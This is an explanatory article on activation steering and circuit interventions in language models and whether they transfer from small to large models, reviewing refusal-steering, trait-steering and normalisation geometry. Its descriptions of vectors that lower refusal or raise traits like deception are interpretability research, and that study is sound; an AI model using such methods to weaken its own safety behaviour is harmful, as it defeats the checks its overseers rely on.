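# Transferring activation steering and circuit interventions from small language models to large ones

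## What are activation steering and circuit interventions, and what does it mean to transfer them?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each input, rather than its weights, which stay fixed after training. For example, someone who wants a chatbot to refuse fewer harmless requests can add a chosen vector (a list of numbers) to its activations each time it produces a word, instead of retraining it or rewording its instructions. Circuit interventions also change activations, but more locally. A researcher identifies the components of the model that carry out a computation, then switches them off or replaces their output. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings. Researchers developed most of these techniques on models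 that are small by current standards. "Transfer" is the usual word for getting them to work on larger models, but it covers several different things.

### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts with one vector for each token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back, so what reaches the top is the original vector plus everything the layers contributed on the way. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, write the step from one layer to the next as

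h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

where h(l) is the residual stream at layer l and F is the computation that the layer performs, which differs from layer to layer. At the top, the model turns the final vector into a score (a logit) for every possible next token.

F has two parts, an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each of which copies information from one token position to another. The MLP layer works on one position at a time and passes the vector through a large bank of simple units called neurons. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) treat the stream as a communication channel between these components. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer deletes it.

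Steering depends on that persistence. If a researcher adds a vector at layer 10, the update equation keeps it in the sum through the final layer. It also changes the input to every later layer, and so changes what those layers add. The final activation therefore shifts by the vector plus these later changes, and the researcher directly controls only the vector.

The size of the stack is given by its depth, which is the number of layers, and its width, which is the number of entries in the residual-stream vector. The smallest GPT-2, which Radford, Wu and colleagues trained at OpenAI and described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), has been the standard model for circuit research. It is compared here with the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, whose dimensions come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

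| | GPT-2 small | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 117 million | 70 billion |
| Layers | 12 | 80 |
| Width | 768 | 8,192 |
| Attention heads per layer | 12 | 64 |
| Attention heads in total | 144 | 5,120 |
| MLP neurons per layer | 3,072 | 28,672 |

Llama 3 also comes in a much larger version than the right-hand column shows, with 405 billion parameters, 126 layers and a width of 16,384.

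### How a steering vector works

The commonest way to build a steering vector is the difference in means. The researcher collects examples that show a behaviour and examples that do not, runs the model on both sets, and records the residual stream at one layer. The vector v is the average activation on the first set minus the average on the second. To steer, the researcher adds a multiple of it while the model runs:

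h' = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative α weakens it.

Suppose a model has a width of three, and the behaviour is refusing a request. Two requests that the model refuses produce the activations (4, 1, 2) and (6, 1, 4), which average to (5, 1, 3). Two that it answers produce (1, 5, 4) and (3, 5, 2), which average to (2, 5, 3). The difference is v = (3, −4, 0). The third entry varied between requests for reasons unrelated to refusal, but it averages to 3 in both pairs, so it cancels in the difference.

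Suppose a new request produces h = (0, 6, 8). With α = 1 the steered activation is (3, 2, 8), and with α = −1 it is (−3, 10, 8). Suppose also that a later component triggers a refusal whenever the first entry exceeds the second. Without steering, the first entry minus the second is −6, so the model answers. With α = 1 the difference is +1, so it refuses. A component that depends only on the third entry receives 8 in every case, so steering doesn't affect it. The added vector has length 5 and the original activation has length 10, so the relative strength c, which is the ratio of the two, is 0.5.

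Real models seem to store more features than the stream has dimensions (superposition), so, unlike in the toy case, few directions are free of other uses. The toy case does show another weakness, which is that the push is the same wherever the activation starts. An activation already at the refusal average of (5, 1, 3) moves to (8, −3, 3), outside the range of the examples. As a result, α sets the size of the push but does not determine how strongly the steered model will show the behaviour, which *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) lists as a major limitation of the method.

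### Origins in 2023

This simple form of the method dates from two 2023 papers. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition, which needs only one pair of prompts. For example, they subtracted the activations on "Hate" from those on "Love" and added the difference to the model's activations on other prompts. They mainly tested GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers and a width of 1,600. They repeated the work on GPT-J-6B and Llama-1-13B, and a later version of the paper added OPT 6.7B and Llama 3 8B. Adding a vector built from the word "weddings" at the best layer raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%. The same vector improved the model's predictions on sentences about weddings, while its predictions on other sentences stayed about as good and its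 score on a test of factual recall barely changed. Steering reduced fluency more in other experiments. When the team steered OPT away from toxic text, the toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but the disfluency score rose from 8.9 to 13.8.

A single pair of prompts is a noisy sample, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), which many later authors cite under Panickssery's former surname, Rimsky. Each pair repeats one multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end, one for the behaviour and one for its opposite, so that little else differs. They tested seven behaviours on the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, adding the vector at every position after the user's prompt. In the larger model, the average probability of the answer that accepts correction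 rose from 0.57 without steering to 0.83 with a multiplier of +1, and fell to 0.45 with −1. The probability of the sycophantic answer barely changed, from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 with the vector added.

To measure side effects, they tested the 13-billion-parameter model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with each question cut down to two answer options. They concluded that steering does not significantly affect performance, which seems fair for most of their vectors. But subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the score from 0.63, without steering, to 0.57. Because guessing between two options earns 0.5, that drop removed nearly half of the model's margin over chance.

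None of the models in either paper has more than 13 billion parameters.

### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions from the activations themselves, whereas a difference in means requires someone to name the behaviour in advance. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. As Bello and colleagues describe it, the decoder holds the directions, called features, and the encoder computes how strongly each is active on a given input. "Sparse" means that nearly all of these strengths are zero at any moment. Researchers label a feature, for example as a topic or a tone, by looking at the texts on which it is active. Steering with an SAE means turning one feature's strength up or down, which moves the residual stream along that feature's direction. By mid-2024,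 SAEs could extract features from models with billions of parameters, according to the history in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out one computation. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes unfinished sentences. One begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". On such sentences, GPT-2 small prefers the right name, here Mary, to the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The paper traced most of this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others direct attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the name that remains. The paper also proposed three tests for a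 circuit. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model, complete if it leaves out nothing that the model uses, and minimal if it contains nothing irrelevant. The paper's circuit did well on these tests but failed the hardest versions, so it only approximates the model's computation.

Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what depends on it. The crude version sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, and suggested that this was because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the usual output as a kind of constant. They instead replaced the output with its average over reference sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. Averaging erased the information about which name was repeated but kept the information that a name belonged there.

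Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different run. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it to non-experts as two prompts and three runs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt for comparison. On the third run, the researcher uses the Colosseum prompt again but overwrites one activation, such as the output of a single MLP layer, with the saved one. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about the landmark. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can locate. Replacing the Louvre prompt with an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would show where the model stores the language of the text. Ablation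 cannot separate information about the landmark from information about the language, because it removes everything in an activation at once.

The direction of the swap also determines what it tests. Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the answers can differ. If a computation needs input from two heads, restoring only one does not bring the behaviour back, but corrupting either one breaks it. If either head is enough on its own, restoring one works and corrupting one has no effect. Testing every head for one pair of prompts, without varying the token position, takes 144 patched runs in GPT-2 small and 5,120 in Llama 3 70B. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse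 patches on the whole stream, and mention faster approximations for large models.

### Three things called transfer

Three measurements show whether a transfer to a large model works, whatever the researcher transfers from the small one. The intended effect is the change in the target behaviour on inputs not used to build the intervention. Specificity means that the intervention doesn't change other behaviour. For example, a vector meant to stop a model from helping thieves is not specific if the model also stops discussing bank loans. Capability loss is the drop in performance on unrelated tasks, such as general knowledge or ordinary text prediction.

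The most modest form of transfer is to repeat the recipe on a larger model. In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied the procedure of Panickssery and colleagues, with one dataset about refusal, to Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They computed a new vector at every layer of each model and tested the layers one at a time, so only the procedure and the data were transferred. They write that larger models become harder to steer "with the same steering vectors", which is misleading because each model had its own vectors. A vector estimated in the model it steers is a native vector. The recipe succeeds if the large model's native vector changes refusal about as much as the small model's did, without losing more specificity or capability. Ali and colleagues measured only the effect on refusal. A weak result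 in such a test is also hard to interpret, because the recipe includes choices of layer, strength and example questions that were tuned on a smaller model.

Transferring the vector itself is more ambitious. If the two models have the same width, the vector needs no conversion. Panickssery and colleagues took vectors from the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had not yet been trained as a chatbot, and added them unchanged to the chat version. Much of the effect survived, especially between layers 10 and 15. When the widths differ, a vector of 768 numbers can't be added to one of 8,192. It first needs a map fitted on activations from both models, like the one Bello and colleagues used to take vectors from Gemma 2B to Gemma 9B. To count as a success, a mapped vector should have nearly the same effect on the target model as the native vector without harming the model's capabilities more, which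 can happen if errors in the map add components unrelated to the behaviour.

With circuits, a researcher carries over an explanation. The three main name movers in GPT-2 small are heads 6 and 9 of layer 9 and head 0 of layer 10. Llama 3 70B also has heads at those positions, but there is no reason to expect them to copy names. Heads can lack counterparts even in closely related models. DistilGPT-2 has six layers, which its makers copied from every other layer of GPT-2 before training the model to imitate GPT-2. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) points out that the circuit's heads in layers 6 to 11 have no direct counterpart there. A researcher can still carry over the description of the roles, in which some components detect the repeated name, some suppress it, and some copy the other name. Elhage and colleagues had this kind of transfer in mind when they studied transformers of at most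 two layers, hoping to find simple patterns that would also apply to larger models.

The account transfers if patching in the large model finds components that fill those roles, and if ablating them removes the ability. The effect should also be specific, so the ablated model should pick the wrong name but still produce a name, and its predictions on ordinary text should hardly get worse. An account can also transfer in part. A large model might follow the same three steps but use more heads, or use MLP layers for part of the computation. The general explanation would still hold, but anyone who wanted to edit the circuit would have to find its components again in the large model.

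## Are larger models harder to steer?

Published studies disagree about whether larger models are harder to steer. Some found that steering weakens as models grow, others found that larger models respond as well or better, and the widest comparison found no clear trend. Each study used the same method to estimate a separate steering vector for each model, so the disagreement doesn't come from transferring vectors between models. Much of it comes from how each study chose the steering strength and which behaviour it tried to change.

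### Studies that found larger models harder to steer

The usual citation for this view is the refusal experiment that Ali and colleagues ran on Llama 2 Chat. They measured how far steering at the best layer changed the rate at which the model picked the refusing answer to a multiple-choice question. They summarised the effect of size with the curve

y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

where y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. It gives about 0.21 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.09 for the 13-billion one and 0.08 for the 70-billion one. Nearly all of the decline therefore falls between the two smaller models, and the curve is almost flat over the fivefold increase that follows. It also has three constants, which the team fitted to three models, so no data remained to test it. Below about 2.3 billion parameters it gives values above 1, which is impossible for a change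 in a probability.

Ali and colleagues guessed that larger models "drown out" the vector because more computation follows it. They also found that steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it. They thought safety training had already pushed the chat models close to maximum refusal, leaving little room to increase it. If the larger models refused more often to begin with, this lack of room could be mistaken for an effect of size.

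A 2026 blog post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, reported a more drastic result for Google's Gemma 3 models. Its author had the AI model Claude run the experiment. Claude computed the difference between the activations at the last word of a sentence that calls the caracara an owl and the same sentence with "hawk". It then steered each Gemma model with this difference at increasing strengths, asked what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon), and recorded how often the answer contained "owl". To measure the damage, it also gave the steered models five simple Python questions. The useful range of strengths lies between the point where a model starts to answer "owl" and the point where its coding collapses. This range narrowed as the models grew, and it vanished in the larger ones, which became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The range also narrowed across the three smaller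 models on two other questions, one about geography and one about planets.

Three questions and five coding tasks are very little evidence. A commenter on the post, who steers with a different method that works on the model's weights, reported no clear limit in the same model family from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* gives some independent support for the idea that large models resist steering. It reports that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes corrected itself in the middle of a steered answer, which smaller models rarely did.

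The third negative result comes from *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026), which compared the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2. The researchers wanted steered models to write examples of toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy and unfaithfulness to a supplied text, which could be used to train safety classifiers. They scored the responses for how strongly they showed the intended behaviour, how coherent they were and how varied their vocabulary was. They then took the harmonic mean of the three scores, which is low if any one of them is low.

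Four behaviours and four ways of building the vector gave 16 comparisons. The smaller model did significantly better in eight, the larger in two, and the other six were inconclusive. The paper also reports that the combined score correlated negatively with size in 14 of the 16, but with only two models this just means that the smaller one scored higher. Deshpande and colleagues limit their conclusion to OLMo.

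### Studies that found no decline, or the opposite

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered a model's choice of software tool. To use a tool, such as one that checks the weather or sends a message, a model first writes the tool's name. For each tool, the team averaged the final-layer activations on two or three requests that called for it. They added 0.7 times the difference between two tools' averages just before the model wrote the name. They used 15 invented tools, which make 210 ordered pairs, and counted a trial as a success if the model wrote the target tool's full name.

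The success rate rose with size in both model families tested at several sizes. In Gemma 3 it was 31% at 1 billion parameters, 56% at 4 billion, 73% at 12 billion and 78% at 27 billion. In Qwen 3 it was 45% at 0.6 billion, 69% at 1.7 billion and 78% at 14 billion. The largest models had almost no room left to improve, because the highest possible success rate was 165 of the 210 pairs, or 79%. Four of the tool names begin with "get", and a push at the last layer can't switch between those four because it can only change the first token that the model writes.

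These results are weaker evidence about steering in general than they appear. The experiment steered at the last layer, so it can't show whether passing through more layers dilutes a vector. At that layer, writing the target's first token for the model worked better than steering, so larger models may have scored higher because they are better at completing a name once it has been started. The result also depends on which tools were tested. When the team resampled the target tools, the uncertainty grew to about 20 points either way, which is small enough to support a gap between the smallest and largest Gemma models but too large to support the smaller differences between sizes. On a set of real airline tools, with 30 trials per model, the four Gemma models scored 60%, 57%, 70% and 47%, in order of size.

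*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025), which Ali also co-authored, compared Llama 3 8B and 70B on personality traits, political bias and safety-related traits such as power-seeking. It varied the steering strength from −10 to +10. Steering moved the multiple-choice answers in the intended direction up to a strength of about +2 in the 8B model and about +6 in the 70B model. The peak effect was the same in both, and the paper describes the 70B curve as a horizontally scaled version of the 8B one.

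If that also holds for Llama 2, it could explain much of the decline in the refusal experiment. A model that needs three times the strength for the same effect will look harder to steer when both models receive the same strength. But the two models' peak effects were equal only on multiple-choice questions from the dataset used to compute the vectors. On new questions, including open-ended ones, steering had no obvious effect in either model.

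Hao and colleagues also conclude that larger models suffer less damage, because the judged coherence of the 70B model's answers fell more slowly as steering strength increased. But the 70B model lost more on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. At a strength of +2, with a vector built from a single example, the 8B model's score dropped 31% relative to its baseline and the 70B model's dropped 60%. With 89 examples, the 8B model scored 4% above its baseline, while the 70B model was still 8% below. The 70B model may write more coherently under steering and still lose more knowledge, so the claim of greater robustness holds only for coherence.

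The broadest claim that larger models are easier to steer comes from work by Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues. In *Aggregate and conquer* (2025), they train a nonlinear classifier at every layer to detect a concept, extract the direction each classifier relies on most, and add these directions at all layers at once. They choose the strength separately for each concept and model. A later version, published in *Science* in February 2026, covered 512 concepts, including fears, moods and places, and found that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable", as quoted in UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*.

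### Why the same coefficient is a different push in each model

A coefficient of α = 1 gives a different relative strength c in each model. In the earlier three-number example, c was 0.5 because the difference in means had length 5 and the activation had length 10. Suppose a larger model also has a difference in means of length 5, but its activations have length 50. Then α = 1 gives c = 0.1, a fifth of the relative strength in the earlier example.

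The length of the residual stream also changes from layer to layer within a model, so *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports the relative strength of each intervention alongside its coefficient.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) found that steering vectors from a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, needed coefficients more than 20 times larger in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B than in Llama 3.2 3B. Size can hardly explain this difference, because the largest of these models has less than twice as many parameters as the smallest.

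The choice of steering strength matters more because increasing it doesn't always produce more of the behaviour. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at coefficients from 1 to 20. For most behaviours, the intended trait grew stronger at first, peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell as the coefficient rose. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a slightly different pattern for Qwen2.5 7B. The concept generally kept getting stronger, but fluency and instruction-following dropped, so a score combining all three again peaked in the middle. If two models are compared at the same coefficient, one may be short of its peak and the other well past it, and both will look hard to steer.

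A fair comparison therefore has to find the layer and strength that suit each model, then score that choice on new examples, because the best of many settings looks good partly by luck. Raj first picks the layer with the largest effect on the behaviour, then the strength with the largest effect that lowers scores on three benchmarks by no more than a set number of points, and tests that fixed setting on new questions. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the effects on behaviour carried over well, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the old and new questions. The limits on capability loss held less reliably. When the permitted loss was one percentage point, only 37.5% of the settings passed both the behaviour and the capability tests on the new data. When it was three points, 72.7% passed.

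### The audit of 17 models

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) applied both corrections to models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They used 24 concepts in matched pairs, such as Paris and Tokyo, or a piano and a dinosaur. The Paris vector was the mean activation on a few sentences about Paris minus the mean on a set of neutral sentences. They added this vector while the model read neutral prompts, such as the start of a sentence about a favourite thing. The score was the rise in the log-probability of Paris words relative to Tokyo words. The concept passed only if, in addition, the Tokyo vector reversed the effect and random vectors did not produce it.

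They first ran an uncorrected version, using the raw vector, the same coefficient for every model, and the probability of the target's first token as the measure. Across five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the effect rose steadily with size, the opposite of what Ali and colleagues reported. But the raw vector's length varied between 12% and 27% of the activation's length, with no clear relation to model size, so some models received more than twice the relative push of others.

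The corrected intervention is

h' = h + c·|h|·d

where d is the steering vector rescaled to length 1, so that every model receives the same relative strength c.

A fair comparison required tuning the layer and strength for each model, not just matching relative strength. When every model was steered two-thirds of the way up the stack at c = 1, the shares of concepts that passed, from the smallest model to the largest, were 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, which looks like a decline. The team then searched three layers and five strengths for each model, chose the best combination on three quarters of the concepts and tested it on the remaining quarter, rotating until every concept had been tested. The shares rose to 0.71, 1.00, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.75. Every model did best about 80% of the way up, the highest layer searched, so the two-thirds layer was too low for all of them.

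With these corrections, the effect grew by 0.31 for each doubling of size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.73. Over the roughly 4.5 doublings from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, that is a total rise of 1.4, with an interval from a fall of 0.5 to a rise of 3.3. The average effect was about 12. Wu, Zhao and Chen say they detected no trend, but they do not treat this as evidence that size makes no difference. They estimate that they would need three to four times as many concepts or models to rule out a slope of 0.3.

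Even that interval is too narrow for a question about size, because it comes from resampling the concepts while keeping the same five models, which leaves out the differences between training runs. Those differences are large. From the smallest model to the largest, the average effects were 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1. An ordinary regression through these averages gives almost the same slope, about 0.3, but a 95% interval from roughly −3.7 to +4.3. At the low end, the effect would fall from about 21 in the smallest model to 4 in the largest, and at the high end it would rise from about 1 to 21, so five models are too few to show whether larger models are harder to steer.

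The audit's diagnosis also needs a qualification, because the apparent rise came from the combination of raw units, a fixed layer and strength, and the first-token measure, not from raw units alone. When the team went back to raw coefficients and a fixed layer but kept the better measure, which contrasts Paris words with Tokyo words, they still found no significant trend (a slope of 0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62).

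The audit searched the larger models more coarsely, over two layers and three steering strengths, and ran most of them at reduced numerical precision. Steering worked in all five, with confidence intervals well above zero, but most of the effects were smaller than in smaller models from the same developer.

| Family | Effect in models up to 14B | Effect in models from 24B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 11.0 (1B), 13.1 (3B), 11.0 (8B) | 4.5 (70B) |
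| Qwen3 | 6.9 to 17.2 (0.6B to 14B) | 4.9 (32B) |
| Qwen2.5 | not tested | 7.1 (72B) |
| Mistral | 7.0 (8B) | 5.5 (24B) |
| Gemma 2 | 21.0 (9B) | 22.9 (27B) |

Because the searches differed, Wu, Zhao and Chen do not infer a trend from these figures. That is reasonable, but the drop from 11.0 to 4.5 in Llama deserves a follow-up. Reduced precision probably isn't the cause, since Qwen3 32B gave similar results at full and reduced precision. The coarse search included the layer at 80% of depth but omitted the lowest strength, 0.25, and the highest, 4. If large models peak at a low relative strength, the coarse search missed the peak and the drop is spurious; otherwise, the drop may be real. Running the full search on the 70B model would show which is the case.

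Another reason not to treat the scores as a measure of usable control is that a vector can raise the probability of Paris words at a strength where the model can no longer write a story about Paris. In a sample from Llama 3.1 8B, adding the Paris vector at c = 0.2 moved a short story to a Parisian street and kept it fluent, but at c = 0.35 the model just repeated "Parisian". The main search used values of c from 0.25 to 4, so most of its settings were stronger than the one that ruined this text.

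### Which earlier results the criticism affects

Of the negative results, the refusal experiment on Llama 2 is the most open to doubt, because the steering vectors may have been too weak for the 70B model. Ali and colleagues tried every layer, which rules out a poor choice of layer, but they scaled each vector to the typical length of the difference vectors and never varied the strength. They suggested trying stronger vectors on larger models as a next step.

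The OLMo comparison has a similar weakness. The tests used the same ten coefficients for both models and compared the models across that range, not at each one's best coefficient. In one of the four methods, the vector had length 1 before scaling, which equalises its absolute length but not its relative strength. The vectors were also added at every layer, so the deeper model received more of them. The 32B model's useful range could lie partly outside the ten values, which would put it at a disadvantage in the comparison.

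The tool-choice results also use a raw coefficient of 0.7, which multiplies a difference whose length varies between pairs and between models. Part of the rise with model size could therefore come from relatively stronger pushes in the larger models. Beaglehole and colleagues avoid this problem by tuning the strength for each model.

The owl experiment is harder to dismiss on these grounds. Changing the unit of strength multiplies both ends of the useful range by the same number, so it can make the range look wider or narrower but can't make it disappear. The larger Gemma models had no useful range. A different layer or a better vector might have produced one, particularly as the first vector contrasted "owl" with "hawk" and not with the right answer, "falcon". Hao and colleagues also varied the strength, so the equal peaks they found in the two Llama 3 models don't depend on the unit either.

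The evidence that larger models are generally harder to steer is limited to two comparisons that didn't tune the steering strength for each model and one small experiment on false facts. The evidence that they are generally easier to steer is no stronger. The studies do indicate that models with 70 billion parameters still respond to steering, and that a coefficient tuned on a small model is a poor guide to the one a large model needs.

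### Facts, traits and the choice of vector

Another difference is that the owl experiment tried to make the models state something false about the world, while Hao and colleagues tried to shift traits such as agreeableness. The post suggests that larger models may recall facts through stronger mechanisms spread over more layers, which a single vector can't easily override. If so, steering against a known fact would get harder as models learn more, but steering a trait would not necessarily.

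Bas and Novak found a related divide within one 8-billion-parameter model. They compared steering the model towards a target behaviour with instructing it to adopt that behaviour, and had GPT-4.1 score each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steering | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
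| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They conclude that a vector can strengthen or weaken a disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. The order of the middle categories is less certain, because personas ranked above personality traits in their separate test across steering strengths. Public figures ranked last in both tests. They used only one size of model and didn't try to make it contradict a fact, so their results support the explanation of the owl result only indirectly. A proper test would steer both facts and traits in one series of models, with the strength tuned for each.

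How well steering works also depends on the kind of target. In the audit, vectors for objects had an average effect of 20.4 in Qwen3 8B, compared with 7.5 for abstract ideas such as freedom. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* found that surface features of a text were harder to steer than richer, more abstract concepts. These findings are compatible because the audit compares kinds of meaning, while the paper compares meaning with form. But two studies of model size can easily disagree if they average over different behaviours.

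The best layer also seems to depend on the target. Ali and colleagues found the largest effect on refusal about 40% of the way through the model's layers. For traits, Hao and colleagues found that the best layer was 15 of 32 in the 8B model and 29 of 80 in the 70B. The audit's vectors worked best 80% of the way through. Its measure gives higher scores for particular words, and late layers are close to the point where the model outputs words, so its finding of no clear trend may not extend to behaviours like refusal.

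Steering sometimes fails because the vector is poor, even though the model can be steered towards the target. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) studied the same 512 concepts as Beaglehole and colleagues and varied the token from which they read the activations. Llama 3.1 8B's prompts end with four fixed tokens that mark the start of its answer. Vectors from the first token steered the model successfully towards 74.5% of the fears on the list, such as a fear of marriage, while vectors from the second succeeded for 9.3%. For moods, the first token had the lowest success rate of the four, at 72.5%, and the third reached 99.0%.

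A researcher who had tried only the second token would have concluded that fears are nearly unsteerable in this model. Someone applying the same recipe to a larger model could make the same mistake, because the informative token may be different there. Davarmanesh and colleagues choose the token separately at each layer, picking the one with the highest attention to the part of the prompt that introduces the concept. On the 8B model, this raised the average success rate from 49.3%, with the single token used in earlier work, to 78.2%. Two further changes to the method raised it to about 95%, and the researchers report improvements in models of up to 70 billion parameters.

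### Training as a rival explanation

Two models of the same size can also respond very differently. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture but was trained on the written reasoning of a larger model. They used questions that invite a familiar error, such as ignoring how common something is in the population. In the Instruct model, changing the coefficient from +5 to −5 steadily raised the share of answers that made the error from 31% to 69%, without producing incoherent text. In the distilled model, the share moved by no more than 5 percentage points, in no consistent direction, even though they tried four layers.

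Size can't explain this difference because both models have 8 billion parameters. The reasoning model still represented the distinction, since a linear classifier could read it from the activations. But Liu and Sreedhar used vectors of length 1 and didn't adjust the steering strength to the length of each model's activations, so the criticism of raw coefficients applies here too. They say that a calibrated intervention or one at several layers might still work.

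In most comparisons, the effect of size is hard to isolate because developers seldom change only the number of parameters. A finding about "newer and larger" models could reflect better data or later training methods as well as size. Even the Qwen3 models in the audit are separate training runs. The Pythia models allow a cleaner comparison because EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained them all on the same data in the same order. In that series, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) counted 5 of 23 concepts as steerable at 160 million parameters and 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion.

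## How does the geometry of activations limit what an added vector can do?

Before each attention or MLP layer in a transformer, a normalisation step rescales a copy of the residual stream to a standard length, leaving the stream itself unchanged. A steering vector added to the stream changes the direction of that copy and shrinks the contribution of everything else in it. The vector's strength relative to the stream therefore matters more than its raw coefficient.

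### What normalisation does to an added vector

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) writes the two halves of a layer as

a(l) = Attention(Norm(h(l)))

m(l) = MLP(Norm(h(l) + a(l)))

The layer then adds a(l) and m(l) to the stream at its original length. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) describes the same arrangement in the Pythia and Qwen models, where normalisation applies to the input of each block and never to the stream. Most recent models use RMSNorm (root-mean-square normalisation), which is

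RMSNorm(h) = g · √d · h / |h|

where d is the width and g is a learned list of scaling factors, one for each entry. GPT-2 uses the older layer normalisation, which also subtracts the average of the entries first.

Suppose the steering vector is perpendicular to the activation h and has relative strength c. This is a reasonable assumption because unrelated vectors with thousands of entries are nearly always close to perpendicular. By Pythagoras, the sum has length |h|√(1+c²), and its direction differs from that of h by an angle of arctan(c). Normalisation divides by that length, so the component along h shrinks from 1 to 1/√(1+c²), and the component along the steering vector becomes c/√(1+c²).

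| Relative strength c | Turn | Original content | Added vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14° | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 27° | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 63° | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 76° | 0.24 | 0.97 |

Raising c from 2 to 4 increases the vector's share by less than a tenth but nearly halves what is left of the original activation. At high strengths, the coefficient mainly controls how much of the prompt remains. An added vector can also ruin the text while most of the original activation remains. The Paris vector reduced Llama 3.1 8B to repeating "Parisian" at c = 0.35, where the turn is 19° and the original content still has 94% of its size.

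The earlier toy example of refusal had no normalisation step, and adding one changes its result. The activation there was (0, 6, 8), with length 10, and steering left the third entry at 8. But steering changed the length, to 8.8 for α = 1, which gives (3, 2, 8), and to 13.2 for α = −1, which gives (−3, 10, 8). After division by the length, the third entry is 0.80 without steering, 0.91 with α = 1 and 0.61 with α = −1. Steering therefore changes the input of a component that depends only on the third entry, even though the steering vector has a zero there. Because the vector is not perpendicular to the activation, the two signs also turn the activation by different angles, 30° for α = 1 and 19° for α = −1.

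Normalisation removes an activation's length from each layer's input, but the residual stream keeps that length, and a longer stream makes every later addition relatively smaller. *A geometric account of activation steering through angle* therefore treats the angle and length of a steered activation as separate settings, and some methods change only the angle.

### How the stream grows with depth

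*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short argument for why the stream gets longer as it passes through the model. Suppose each layer adds a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction. The squared lengths of unrelated vectors add, so after L layers the expected squared length is L and the length is about √L. Growth is faster if the additions point partly along the existing stream. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that only additions that systematically oppose the stream would prevent growth. In its experiments, the stream in standard models became up to 120 times as long as in an architecture designed to avoid this growth.

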